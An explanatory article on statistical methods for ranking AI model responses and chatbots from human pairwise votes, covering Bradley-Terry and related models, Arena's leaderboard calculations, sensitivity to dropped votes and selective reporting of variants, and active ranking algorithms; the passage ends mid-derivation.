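# Ranking model responses from human comparisons and grades

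## How judgements become a ranking, and how a method is assessed

People compare and grade the outputs of AI models in very large numbers. Public leaderboards use these judgements to rank chatbots, and developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the kind of response that people preferred. Both uses need a method that turns scattered judgements into a ranking. The people who judge are called raters, and the things being ranked, which can be single responses or whole models, are called items. Raters may give grades, which need their own statistical models, but most of the theory starts from a simpler judgement, the choice between two items.

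Raters disagree, and the same rater may answer the same question differently on another day. Some raters click without reading, and a few want a particular model to win. How far a ranking can be trusted depends on which of these problems its method accounts for.

### From votes to scores

Suppose a chatbot produces three responses, A, B and C, to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", and eleven raters each compare two of them.

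| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | A wins 2, B wins 1 |
| B against C | 3 | B wins 2, C wins 1 |
| A against C | 5 | A wins 4, C wins 1 |

The votes are evidence about the preference matrix, a table $P$ whose entry $P(i,j)$ is the probability that a rater prefers item $i$ to item $j$. One of the two always wins, so $P(j,i) = 1 - P(i,j)$; a tie can count as half a win for each. The simplest estimate of $P(i,j)$ is the share of votes between $i$ and $j$ that $i$ won, which gives 0.67 for A over B, 0.67 for B over C and 0.80 for A over C. This works for three items, but a hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need its own votes. Most methods therefore assume that the entries are related, so that a vote on one pair also provides information about others.

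The commonest assumption of this sort is the Bradley-Terry model, and one way to reach it goes through odds. The odds of $i$ over $j$ are $P(i,j)/P(j,i)$. In the votes above they are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. Now assume that odds multiply along a chain, so that A must beat C at 4 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty justifications for the model and credit this one to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. The rest is short. Pick any item $r$ as a reference and write $\gamma_i$ for the odds of $i$ over $r$. Going from $i$ to $j$ by way of $r$ gives odds of $\gamma_i/\gamma_j$, and turning odds back into a probability gives

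$$P(i,j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}, \qquad s_i = \ln \gamma_i .$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score difference $s_i - s_j$, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are equal. With C as the reference, the strengths $\gamma$ of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1, and their scores $s$ are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, because only differences matter, so analysts fix the scale by setting one score to zero or making the scores sum to zero. A hundred items then need 99 numbers instead of a separate probability for each of the 4,950 pairs.

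Real votes seldom multiply as neatly as these, and fitting the model means looking for the best compromise. If raters preferred $i$ to $j$ on $w_{ij}$ occasions, the model gives the whole set of votes the log-likelihood

$$\log L(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log P(i,j),$$

and the maximum-likelihood scores are those that make it largest. Its slope with respect to $s_i$ is the number of wins item $i$ collected minus the number the model expects for it. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the fitted scores reproduce every item's total wins, though not necessarily its results against each opponent.

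If one of the five raters who compared A with C switches to C, A's lead on that pair shrinks to 3 votes against 2, and no scores can match all three vote shares any more. The best fit now gives B a 0.58 chance against C and A a 0.65 chance against C. A's estimated chance against B drops from 0.67 to 0.58, although nobody changed a vote on that pair. Sharing information between pairs reduces the number of votes needed, but it also lets one bad vote distort estimates for pairs that the rater never saw.

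Sometimes no finite fit exists. If an item has won every comparison, raising its score always improves the likelihood, so the score has no finite best value. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a finite fit, which goes back to a 1957 result by Ford. However the items are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. When the votes don't meet this condition, a penalty on extreme scores keeps the fit finite.

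Scoring items this way dates back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He proposed that a specimen, such as a lifted weight or a sample of handwriting, makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. He spaced his scale so that the impressions follow a normal distribution. In his simplest version, all specimens vary equally, and a specimen that wins 75% of the votes against another is 0.95 units above it, where the unit is the standard deviation of a single specimen's impressions. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, worked out the model with strengths $\gamma$ for chess tournaments in which the players had not all met equally often.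 Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, considers that paper well ahead of its time; the field then saw little activity for some 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reached the same model independently in 1952. In a passage reprinted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they advised readers to compare items by the logarithms of the strengths, which are the scores $s$.

In both Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's, each item has a score, random noise is added to it, and the item with the larger total wins. The models differ in the noise they use, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Thurstone's model uses normal noise, while Bradley-Terry uses noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve common in the statistics of extremes. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are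 usually very similar.

When raters rank several responses at once, the rankings are usually modelled with Plackett-Luce, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings. It draws items one after another, each with probability proportional to its strength among the items still left. If responses A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.38. The reverse ranking has a probability of 0.05. The model assumes Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the relative chances of two items do not depend on which other items are available. This assumption fails when some responses are nearly identical. If we add a response D that differs from A by one comma, and so also has a strength of 4, the model lowers B's chance of first place from 2/7 to 2/11, even though a rater who liked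 B best has no reason to switch to a near-copy of A.

### A few models or many responses

The same formula is used for two very different tasks. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, ranks whole models, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its use of Bradley-Terry scores. Sun and colleagues report that, as of 2024, Arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with the average model appearing in over 26,000. Arena needs only one score per model and never has to score a model that has not yet been compared, so a plain Bradley-Terry fit is enough.

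Training data are different. Developers generate responses to many prompts, and each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ votes. Separate scores for each response can't be usefully estimated from these votes. The pairs have no items in common, so scores can't be compared across pairs, and the winner of each pair has never lost, so its estimated score goes to infinity. Even if these scores could be estimated, they would be of little use, because training keeps producing responses that no rater has seen.

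A reward model gets round the shortage by making the score a function of the response's features. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where the function $r$ has one set of parameters for all responses. In practice the features are usually an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and $r$ is a neural network. A toy version shows the principle. Suppose the fit awards 1.5 points for a correct explanation and takes off 0.2 for each sentence. A correct response of three sentences scores 0.9 and a wrong one of two sentences scores −0.4, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the correct one with probability 0.79, though no one has voted on either. Every vote in the data helps to estimate the same two weights. A false vote also reaches further than it would on a leaderboard,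 since it shifts weights that apply to every response.

Sun and colleagues doubt that training a reward model requires the Bradley-Terry form. A developer who wants to pick the best of several responses needs only their order, and any function that rises with the true reward preserves it. They propose ordinary classifiers instead and report good results over more than 12,000 experimental runs. The argument is convincing for picking the best response, but less useful for reading the size of a score difference as a probability of winning, for instance on a leaderboard.

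### Which item is the best one?

Suppose now that votes are unlimited and the preference matrix of three responses is known exactly:

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **B** | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| **C** | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that raters prefer it to every other item with probability above one half. B has the highest Borda score, which is the probability that an item beats another item drawn uniformly at random. B's score is the average of 0.49 and 0.90. More votes will not resolve the disagreement between the two criteria, because it does not come from sampling error.

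Either A or B could reasonably be ranked first. No majority prefers another response to A, which is a good reason to publish A. But A wins both its contests narrowly, and the Condorcet criterion ignores margins. B ranks first under Borda because it beats C by a large margin. A Borda ranking always depends on which items are included, and B loses first place if C is removed. This is awkward if C was a poor response that nobody would have shown to a user.

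Fitting a Bradley-Terry model hides this choice. The model requires odds to multiply along the chain, which would mean A beats C with probability 0.90. The actual probability is 0.51, so no set of scores fits. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the maximum-likelihood scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.62 for C. These scores give the same ranking as Borda because they must reproduce total wins, but they put A's chance of beating B at 0.37 when the true probability is 0.51. If the pair A and B gets twenty times as many votes as either other pair, A moves into first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed. When the model does not fit, the ranking depends partly on which pairs the raters happened to see.

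A Condorcet winner need not exist. For example, suppose one third of raters prefer A to B to C, another third prefer B to C to A, and the rest prefer C to A to B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. All three Borda scores are exactly one half. Bradley-Terry also gives the items equal scores, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one. Thurstone saw this danger and thought it safe to extend his law from one observer to a group only if prejudices did not split the group. A method guaranteed to find the Condorcet winner when there is one has no guarantee on such a matrix. The most one can offer is a lottery, in which a response drawn at random from the three has an even chance against any fixed rival.

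### Counting votes and counting losses

Some methods use whatever votes arrive, while others choose which pair of responses to show next. Researchers judge the second kind by one of two measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Sample complexity is the number of judgements a method needs to get the ranking, or just the best item, right with a stated probability such as 95%. It depends mostly on the gap $\Delta$, which is how far an item is from whatever the method must distinguish it from. For a pair, the gap is the distance of $P(i,j)$ from one half. Halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. By the rule of thumb that pollsters use, separating A from B in the table above takes about 9,600 votes, which bring the margin of error down to one percentage point. Separating B from C, which have a gap of 0.40, takes six.

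Regret measures what learning costs while it goes on: the total shortfall over $T$ rounds between what the learner chose and a stated benchmark, usually the best fixed choice in hindsight. The learner here is an algorithm, and the usual setting is the dueling bandit, a problem in which it picks two items each round and sees only which one won. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the common formula. If $i^*$ is the best item and the learner shows $i_t$ and $j_t$ in round $t$,

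$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\left(P(i^*,i_t)-\tfrac12\right)+\left(P(i^*,j_t)-\tfrac12\right)}{2}.$$

Comparing the best item with itself adds no regret, but it also gives no new information. Weak regret, a more lenient version, is zero whenever one of the two items is the best. It suits cases where a user reads both answers and keeps the better one.

Sample complexity counts every vote equally, whereas the regret of a vote depends on the items compared. If A is the benchmark in the table above, a learner that settles on B and compares it with itself for 10,000 rounds has a total regret of 100, or 0.01 points per round. That loss is small, but these comparisons can never show that A is better.

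The opposite happens when weak items are informative. Suppose one method pairs every candidate with a response so poor that the best item beats it 90% of the time, and finds the best item after 1,000 votes. Each vote adds at least 0.2 to the regret, so the total is at least 200. A second method needs 3,000 votes but shows only items within 0.01 of the best, so its regret is at most 30. A developer who pays annotators to read drafts should probably prefer the first method because it needs fewer votes. The second looks better on a live service, where every poor response reaches a user.

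The measures are related. A method can find the best item first and then show only that item. Each round adds at most 0.5 to the regret, so the search adds at most half the number of votes it uses. However, Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the method must know $T$ in advance. A wrong choice adds regret in every remaining round, so the method must be more certain of its choice when the run is longer.

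### What raters may do

Both measures rest on an assumption about where the answers come from. A stochastic rater gives answers that are random draws from fixed probabilities. A pool of annotators of whom 60% prefer the shorter of two responses behaves like this if each question goes to an annotator chosen at random, because every vote then has the same odds. Sun and colleagues describe each annotator as answering predictably from personal biases, so the chance lies in who receives the question. Careless annotators also fit this description. If a fifth of the pool starts clicking at random, the 60% becomes 58% and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. The method still reaches the right answer eventually, but it needs about half as many votes again.

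In the corruption setting, an adversary may alter the answers of an otherwise stochastic rater up to a total amount $C$, the corruption budget. Suppose honest raters prefer model A to model B with probability 0.51, and employees of B's maker flip 200 votes. After 10,000 votes, A should lead by about 5,100 to 4,900, and the flips reverse that result exactly. Collecting more votes helps, because the honest lead keeps growing while the number of flipped votes stays at 200. Once the total passes 20,000, A can expect to be ahead again. If honest raters preferred A with probability 0.60, this would happen once the total passed 2,000.

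An adversarial rater's judgements, or the probabilities behind them, may take any values in each round. The term also covers raters with no malice, such as users who prefer long answers for months and then prefer short ones once most of them have moved to a phone app. No single preference matrix describes both periods, and no ranking is right throughout, so the number of votes needed to get the ranking right is no longer meaningful. Regret still is, because it compares the learner with the fixed choice that would have done best over all $T$ rounds, but it can be a weak benchmark. If long answers beat short ones 90% of the time in the first half and lose 90% of the time in the second, either fixed choice wins only half the time overall, and a learner with no regret may have shown users the wrong kind of answer half the time.

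## How Arena ranks chatbots from public votes

Arena's leaderboard assumes that visitors' votes are partly random but that their underlying preferences stay the same. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues report in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) that it collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 243 public models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena now runs separate leaderboards for text, images, web development and other tasks, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new entries on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026.

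### From a battle to a rank

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The ranking counts the last two as ties, so two excellent answers affect the scores the same way as two useless ones.

Arena excludes some votes from the ranking. It caps the number of votes it keeps for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes when it described the rule in July 2025. It also excludes votes from conversations in which a language model detects that the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking "What is your name?". These make up less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to guard against careless and malicious voting.

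Arena also chooses which models to pair. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models may appear more often. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. To keep the most frequent pairings from dominating the scores, the fit weights each battle in inverse proportion to the number of battles between that pair. If one pair has 2,000 battles and another has 500, each battle between the second pair counts four times as much.

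To illustrate the rest of the calculation, suppose models X, Y and Z have 240 battles per pair, so all battles have equal weight.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties | First model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 108 | 84 | 48 | 0.55 |
| Y against Z | 120 | 72 | 48 | 0.60 |
| X against Z | 132 | 60 | 48 | 0.65 |

The last column counts a tie as half a win for each side. X then has 288 wins, Y has 252 and Z has 180. Bradley-Terry scores must reproduce these totals, so with Z's score fixed at zero we need

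$$\sigma(s_X - s_Y) + \sigma(s_X) = \frac{288}{240}, \qquad \sigma(s_Y - s_X) + \sigma(s_Y) = \frac{252}{240},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The solution is $s_X = 0.615$ and $s_Y = 0.410$. These scores predict shares of 0.551, 0.601 and 0.649, very close to the observed ones.

Arena publishes its scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of $s$ therefore equals about 174 points. If we set the average at 1,000, X scores 1,047, Y scores 1,012 and Z scores 941.

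Each score has a 95% confidence interval. Arena used to compute these intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the votes, refitting the scores each time and measuring how much they varied. In July 2025 it switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with far less computing. In our example, the formula gives each model a margin of about 19 points either way.

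The intervals determine how Arena reports ranks. A model's raw rank is simply its position by score. Its rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- the best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
- the worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end.

X's interval runs from 1,029 to 1,066 and Y's from 993 to 1,031. They overlap by two points, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2. Z's interval ends at 960, below both of the others, so its rank spread contains only 3.

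Real spreads can be much wider. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes an example fitted to votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points, and its interval doesn't overlap any other in the printed top ten. Grok 4 has a raw rank of 3, but its interval runs from 1,078 to 1,108, which gives it a rank spread of 2 to 8 among those ten.

The rank spread is conservative when comparing any two models. X leads Y by 36 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 32, so a direct test would tell them apart even though their intervals overlap. The rank spread is less conservative for the leaderboard as a whole, because each interval has a 5% chance of missing its model's true score. On a board of 100 models, we should expect about five misses.

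### What a tie tells the fit

Counting a tie as half a win is easy, but it throws information away. A pair that splits 100 battles evenly and a pair that ties all 100 look identical to the fit. Two older extensions of Bradley-Terry add a parameter for ties. In Rao and Kupper's model of 1967, a judge votes for a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Davidson's model of 1970 puts the probabilities of a win for $i$, a win for $j$ and a tie in the proportions

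$$\gamma_i : \gamma_j : \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j},$$

where $\gamma$ is a model's strength and $\nu$ controls how common ties are. In both models, ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer.

For X and Y alone, the ratio of strengths under Davidson's model is the ratio of their decisive votes, 108 to 84, or 1.29. The 48 ties affect only $\nu$, which is 0.50. Arena's rule counts each tie as half a win for each model, which gives a ratio of 132 to 108, or 1.22. From the same votes, X therefore leads by 44 points under Davidson's model and by 35 under Arena's rule, so scores from the two methods shouldn't be compared directly.

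When Ameli and colleagues applied the two older models to Arena's data, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. A single tie parameter seems to be too crude, which is plausible, since two models from the same developer may write very similar answers and tie more often than their scores suggest. A separate parameter for every pair would be too many, so their extension builds each pair's threshold from the two models involved,

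$$\eta_{ij} = g_i\cdot\phi_j + g_j\cdot\phi_i,$$

where the fit estimates the $g$ values and the $\phi$ values are fixed in advance. In its simplest form this adds one parameter per model. They report that errors for ties fell by a factor of about 100, with a comparable improvement for wins and losses. The extension also estimates how the performances of different models are correlated, which helps to group models into tiers. A better account of ties does not by itself mean that Arena's order is wrong, because half-wins can still put the models in the right order.

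### Style control

Voters may also respond to how an answer looks. A Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model, so Arena can add further terms to it:

$$\ln\frac{P(i,j)}{P(j,i)} = s_i - s_j + \beta z .$$

Here $z$ measures how the two answers differ in style, for instance in length or formatting, and $\beta$ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The fit estimates $\beta$ together with the scores.

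Suppose models A and B meet in 450 battles. A gives the longer answer in 300 of them and wins 200 of those. In the other 150, its answer is shorter and it wins 50. A wins 56% overall, so the ordinary fit puts it ahead. Now let $z$ be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. A's odds of winning are 2 to 1 when its answer is longer and 1 to 2 when it is shorter, so the fit with $z$ gives the models equal scores and sets $\beta$ to 0.69. A led in the ordinary fit only because it wrote the longer answer more often.

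The correction is right if visitors were impressed by length alone, but it takes away credit that A had earned if the longer answers won because they contained useful detail. The votes fit both explanations equally well, so it is hard to tell from them whether A deserved its lead. A style-controlled score is best read as an estimate of who would win if both answers had the same style. The right correction can also differ between tasks. In August 2025 Arena went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry as the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

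Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two random models. Visitors in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026, when it began to count these votes. If equal models won 55% of their battles from the left, for example, the position term would account for an advantage of about 35 points.

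### When earlier votes decide which models meet

A platform can learn faster by collecting more votes on the comparisons it is least sure about. It may also want to show strong models more often to keep visitors happy. Both policies use earlier votes to choose later pairs, so the votes are no longer an independent sample, as ordinary confidence intervals assume.

For example, if a model with a true win rate of 0.5 gets a second battle only after winning its first, its recorded win rate is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The average is 0.375, which is too low because the model never gets a second battle to make up for a first loss, but may lose the second battle after a first win.

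Uneven sampling also distorts the fitted order when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called PP-Rank. It weights each human vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would show that pair of models at that moment. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of appearing counts 50 times, and a vote on a pair with a 20% chance counts five times. On average, every pair then has equal influence.

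Large weights make the estimates noisy, and PP-Rank reduces the noise with an LLM judge, a language model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The judge can rate many prompts on which nobody has voted. Its predictions may be biased, so the method uses the human votes to measure and subtract the bias. For the win rate of a single pair $a$, the basic estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,A_t=a}\frac{y_t - f(x_t)}{\pi_t(a)} .$$

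Here $f$ is the judge's prediction, $\tilde x_i$ are the $N$ prompts without human votes, $A_t$ is the pair shown in round $t$, $y_t$ is the human vote, and $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of showing pair $a$. Suppose the judge predicts that the first model wins 70% of the time on the prompts without votes. On the prompts with votes, the judge predicts 68% and people prefer the model 60% of the time, after weighting. The judge's prediction is 8 points too high there, so subtracting 8 points from 70% gives an estimate of 62%.

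The full method multiplies the judge's predictions by a tuning weight, which it sets near zero if the judge is uninformative. To rank models, it applies the same correction to the equations that determine the Bradley-Terry scores.

Sargent and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples even when Bradley-Terry is wrong. Here, "valid" means that the intervals cover the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed mix of prompts, with every pair given equal weight. Those scores rank models in the same order as Borda, so they can put another model above a Condorcet winner. The proof also requires the selection probabilities to converge over time and every pair to keep some minimum chance of appearing. It assumes that human preferences stay the same, and Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

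To test the method, Sargent and colleagues ranked ten models on real prompts and responses, with 10,000 simulated human votes per trial. One policy, a variant of Arena's from 2025, gave models in the top 30% three times the usual weight in the draw. Without inverse-probability weights, 90% intervals covered the true score difference only 72% of the time for the worst-affected pair. With the weights, coverage rose to 88%. PP-Rank had the same coverage and cut the mean squared error by a further 34%. Intervals from the judge alone had zero coverage for at least one pair. The 72% figure does not apply to Arena's current intervals, because Arena reweights its battles.

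A separate experiment measured how often each method correctly certified the best model. Uniform sampling did so in 38% of trials, adaptive sampling in 52%, and PP-Rank with the same adaptive sampling in 74%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because a reward model stood in for the human voters and the LLM judges may agree with it more than they would with people. There is still room for improvement, as the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank spread of 1 to 29.

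### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few of its existing votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Testing every possible set is infeasible, so they used an approximation.

Huang and colleagues fit the scores once and calculate how the gap between two models would change if any single vote counted slightly less. They then estimate the effect of dropping several votes by adding up their separate effects, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. The votes with the largest effects are usually upsets, in which a strong model lost to a weak one. Finally, they remove the most influential votes and refit the scores exactly. Any change of order they report is therefore real, but they can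 miss sets of votes that matter only in combination.

| Data | Judges | Votes or matches dropped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
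| MT-bench | LLM | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data changed which of two preview versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to review the answers, and its judgment differed from the human vote both times.

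The result has more to do with the small gap between the two models than with the quality of the votes. The models were practically tied, and the raw rank had to put one of them first. Suppose a model has 5,000 battles and loses one that it had a 90% chance of winning. Removing that loss raises its score by roughly 0.2 points. If two such votes are enough to change the leader, the top two models must be less than half a point apart, while the intervals in the *Arena-Rank* example extend at least five points on either side.

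Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting every battle that involved the second-placed model. It then took 38 votes to change the leader, and 63 after they also deleted the battles of the third, fourth and fifth models. The sports data fit the same pattern. First place was unstable in a ranking based on almost 110,000 basketball games and much closer to stable in one based on 278 tennis matches.

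The scores could still be roughly right despite this. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials, and on every other dataset the leader never changed. The worst-case search selects the votes that favour one side, which ordinary sampling error would almost never do.

Confidence intervals make the rankings less sensitive to a few votes, but they do not remove the sensitivity, because any rule with a cut-off will have some models close to it. When Huang and colleagues used Arena's interval-based ranks, it took 29 votes instead of two to change the group of models in first place on Chatbot Arena.

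MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, was the only AI benchmark in the study for which the search found no 1% of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is due to its expert annotators and more demanding questions. They may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a near tie for first place less likely, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

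### Publishing the best of several scores

The explanation so far assumes that a model's score enters the leaderboard whether it is good or bad. Singh and colleagues found that some developers had tested several private variants of a model and published only the one they preferred. The researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and ten to Google. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

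Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Each measured score is the true score plus sampling error, and the highest one is likely to have had a lucky error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat s_k] .$$

If the standard error is 10 points, the higher-scoring of two identical variants will score about 6 points too high on average. The highest-scoring of ten will be about 15 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, because it assumes the score wasn't selected for being the highest. With 27 identical variants, there is about a 50% chance that the winner's whole 95% interval lies above its true score.

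Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The simulations are harder to use because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

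Arena objected that the simulations mix up luck, which fades as a model collects more votes, with real differences in quality between variants, and that helping a developer find the best variant is a legitimate use of a leaderboard. This is a fair criticism of the simulations, and it also applies to the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which may differ in quality. It doesn't apply to the identical copies, although two scores with margins of about 20 points can easily differ by 17 points by chance. Even when the chosen score is accurate, a developer who can choose among many variants has an advantage over one who submits a single model.

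Arena's policy of April 2026 still lets any developer test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena's main safeguard is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its public release. The new votes reduce errors caused by luck. If a variant's score was 20 points too high by chance after 1,000 votes, another 9,000 votes shrink the error to about 2 points, even if the old votes still count.

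The dispute also covered who benefits from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that 41 fully open-source models had received only 8.9% of it. LMArena disputed several of their claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it planned improvements. The company put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count open-weight models, whose parameters are public, separately and give them another 29.7%. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

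Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. New votes cannot correct for this kind of advantage, because a model trained on what Arena's visitors ask does win more often on Arena.

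## How many comparisons a ranking needs when the method chooses the pairs

A platform that shows every pair of models equally often keeps collecting votes on pairs whose order is already clear. An active method avoids this by using earlier votes to choose the next pair, while a passive method chooses all the pairs in advance.

Heckel, Shah and colleagues worked out how many comparisons an active method can save when raters are stochastic (*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, 2016). Their method ranks items by Borda score and can find the best item, the top $k$ items or the full order. It assumes nothing about the preference matrix except that items the ranking must separate have different scores.

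### Setting items aside as their place becomes clear

To find the top $k$, the method, called Active Ranking, repeats these steps until every item has a place:

1. Compare each undecided item once with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those that already have a place.
2. Update the undecided item's estimated score, which is the share of these comparisons that it has won.
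3. Put an item in the top $k$ if its estimate is above the $(k+1)$-th highest by more than a set margin. Rule it out if its estimate is below the $k$-th highest by more than that margin. Each item that enters the top set leaves one fewer place to fill.

Because the opponents are random, every comparison in step 1 is a direct sample of the item's Borda score. After $t$ rounds the margin is $4\alpha_t$, where

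$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(125\,n\,\ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\right)}{t}}$$

and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate stays within $\alpha_t$ of the true score for the whole run. This is a stronger promise than an ordinary 95% interval makes. An ordinary interval is right 95% of the time at one moment chosen in advance, and anyone who checks it after every vote will eventually catch it being wrong. The slowly growing term $\ln(1.12\,t)$ allows for the repeated checks.

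Suppose we want the best two of four responses whose true scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table uses a narrower margin that Heckel and colleagues also tried, with $\delta$ at 5%.

| | A | B | C | D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 rounds | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| After 130 rounds | in | 0.608 | 0.408 | out | 0.197 |

After 30 rounds, A is 0.400 above C, which has the third-highest estimate, so A is in the top two. D is 0.400 below B and drops out. B and C continue for another 100 rounds, until the difference between them exceeds the margin. The run takes 320 comparisons, while comparing all four responses for 130 rounds would have taken 520.

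The algorithm saves comparisons by never measuring A and D again, which is also a risk. If a run of false votes at the start puts an item in the wrong place, the algorithm never rechecks it. In a passive count, later honest votes can still outweigh the false ones.

### Why a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$. After $Q$ comparisons, A should have about $Q\Delta$ more wins than half of $Q$, but luck typically shifts its total by about $\sqrt{Q}/2$ wins in either direction. The expected excess grows faster than the effect of luck, and the two are equal at $Q = 1/(4\Delta^2)$. If $\Delta = 0.01$, this happens after 2,500 comparisons, when both are 25 wins.

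A reliable answer takes longer. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent answers is likely to stray, gives

$$\Pr(\text{A is not ahead after } Q \text{ comparisons}) \le e^{-2Q\Delta^2},$$

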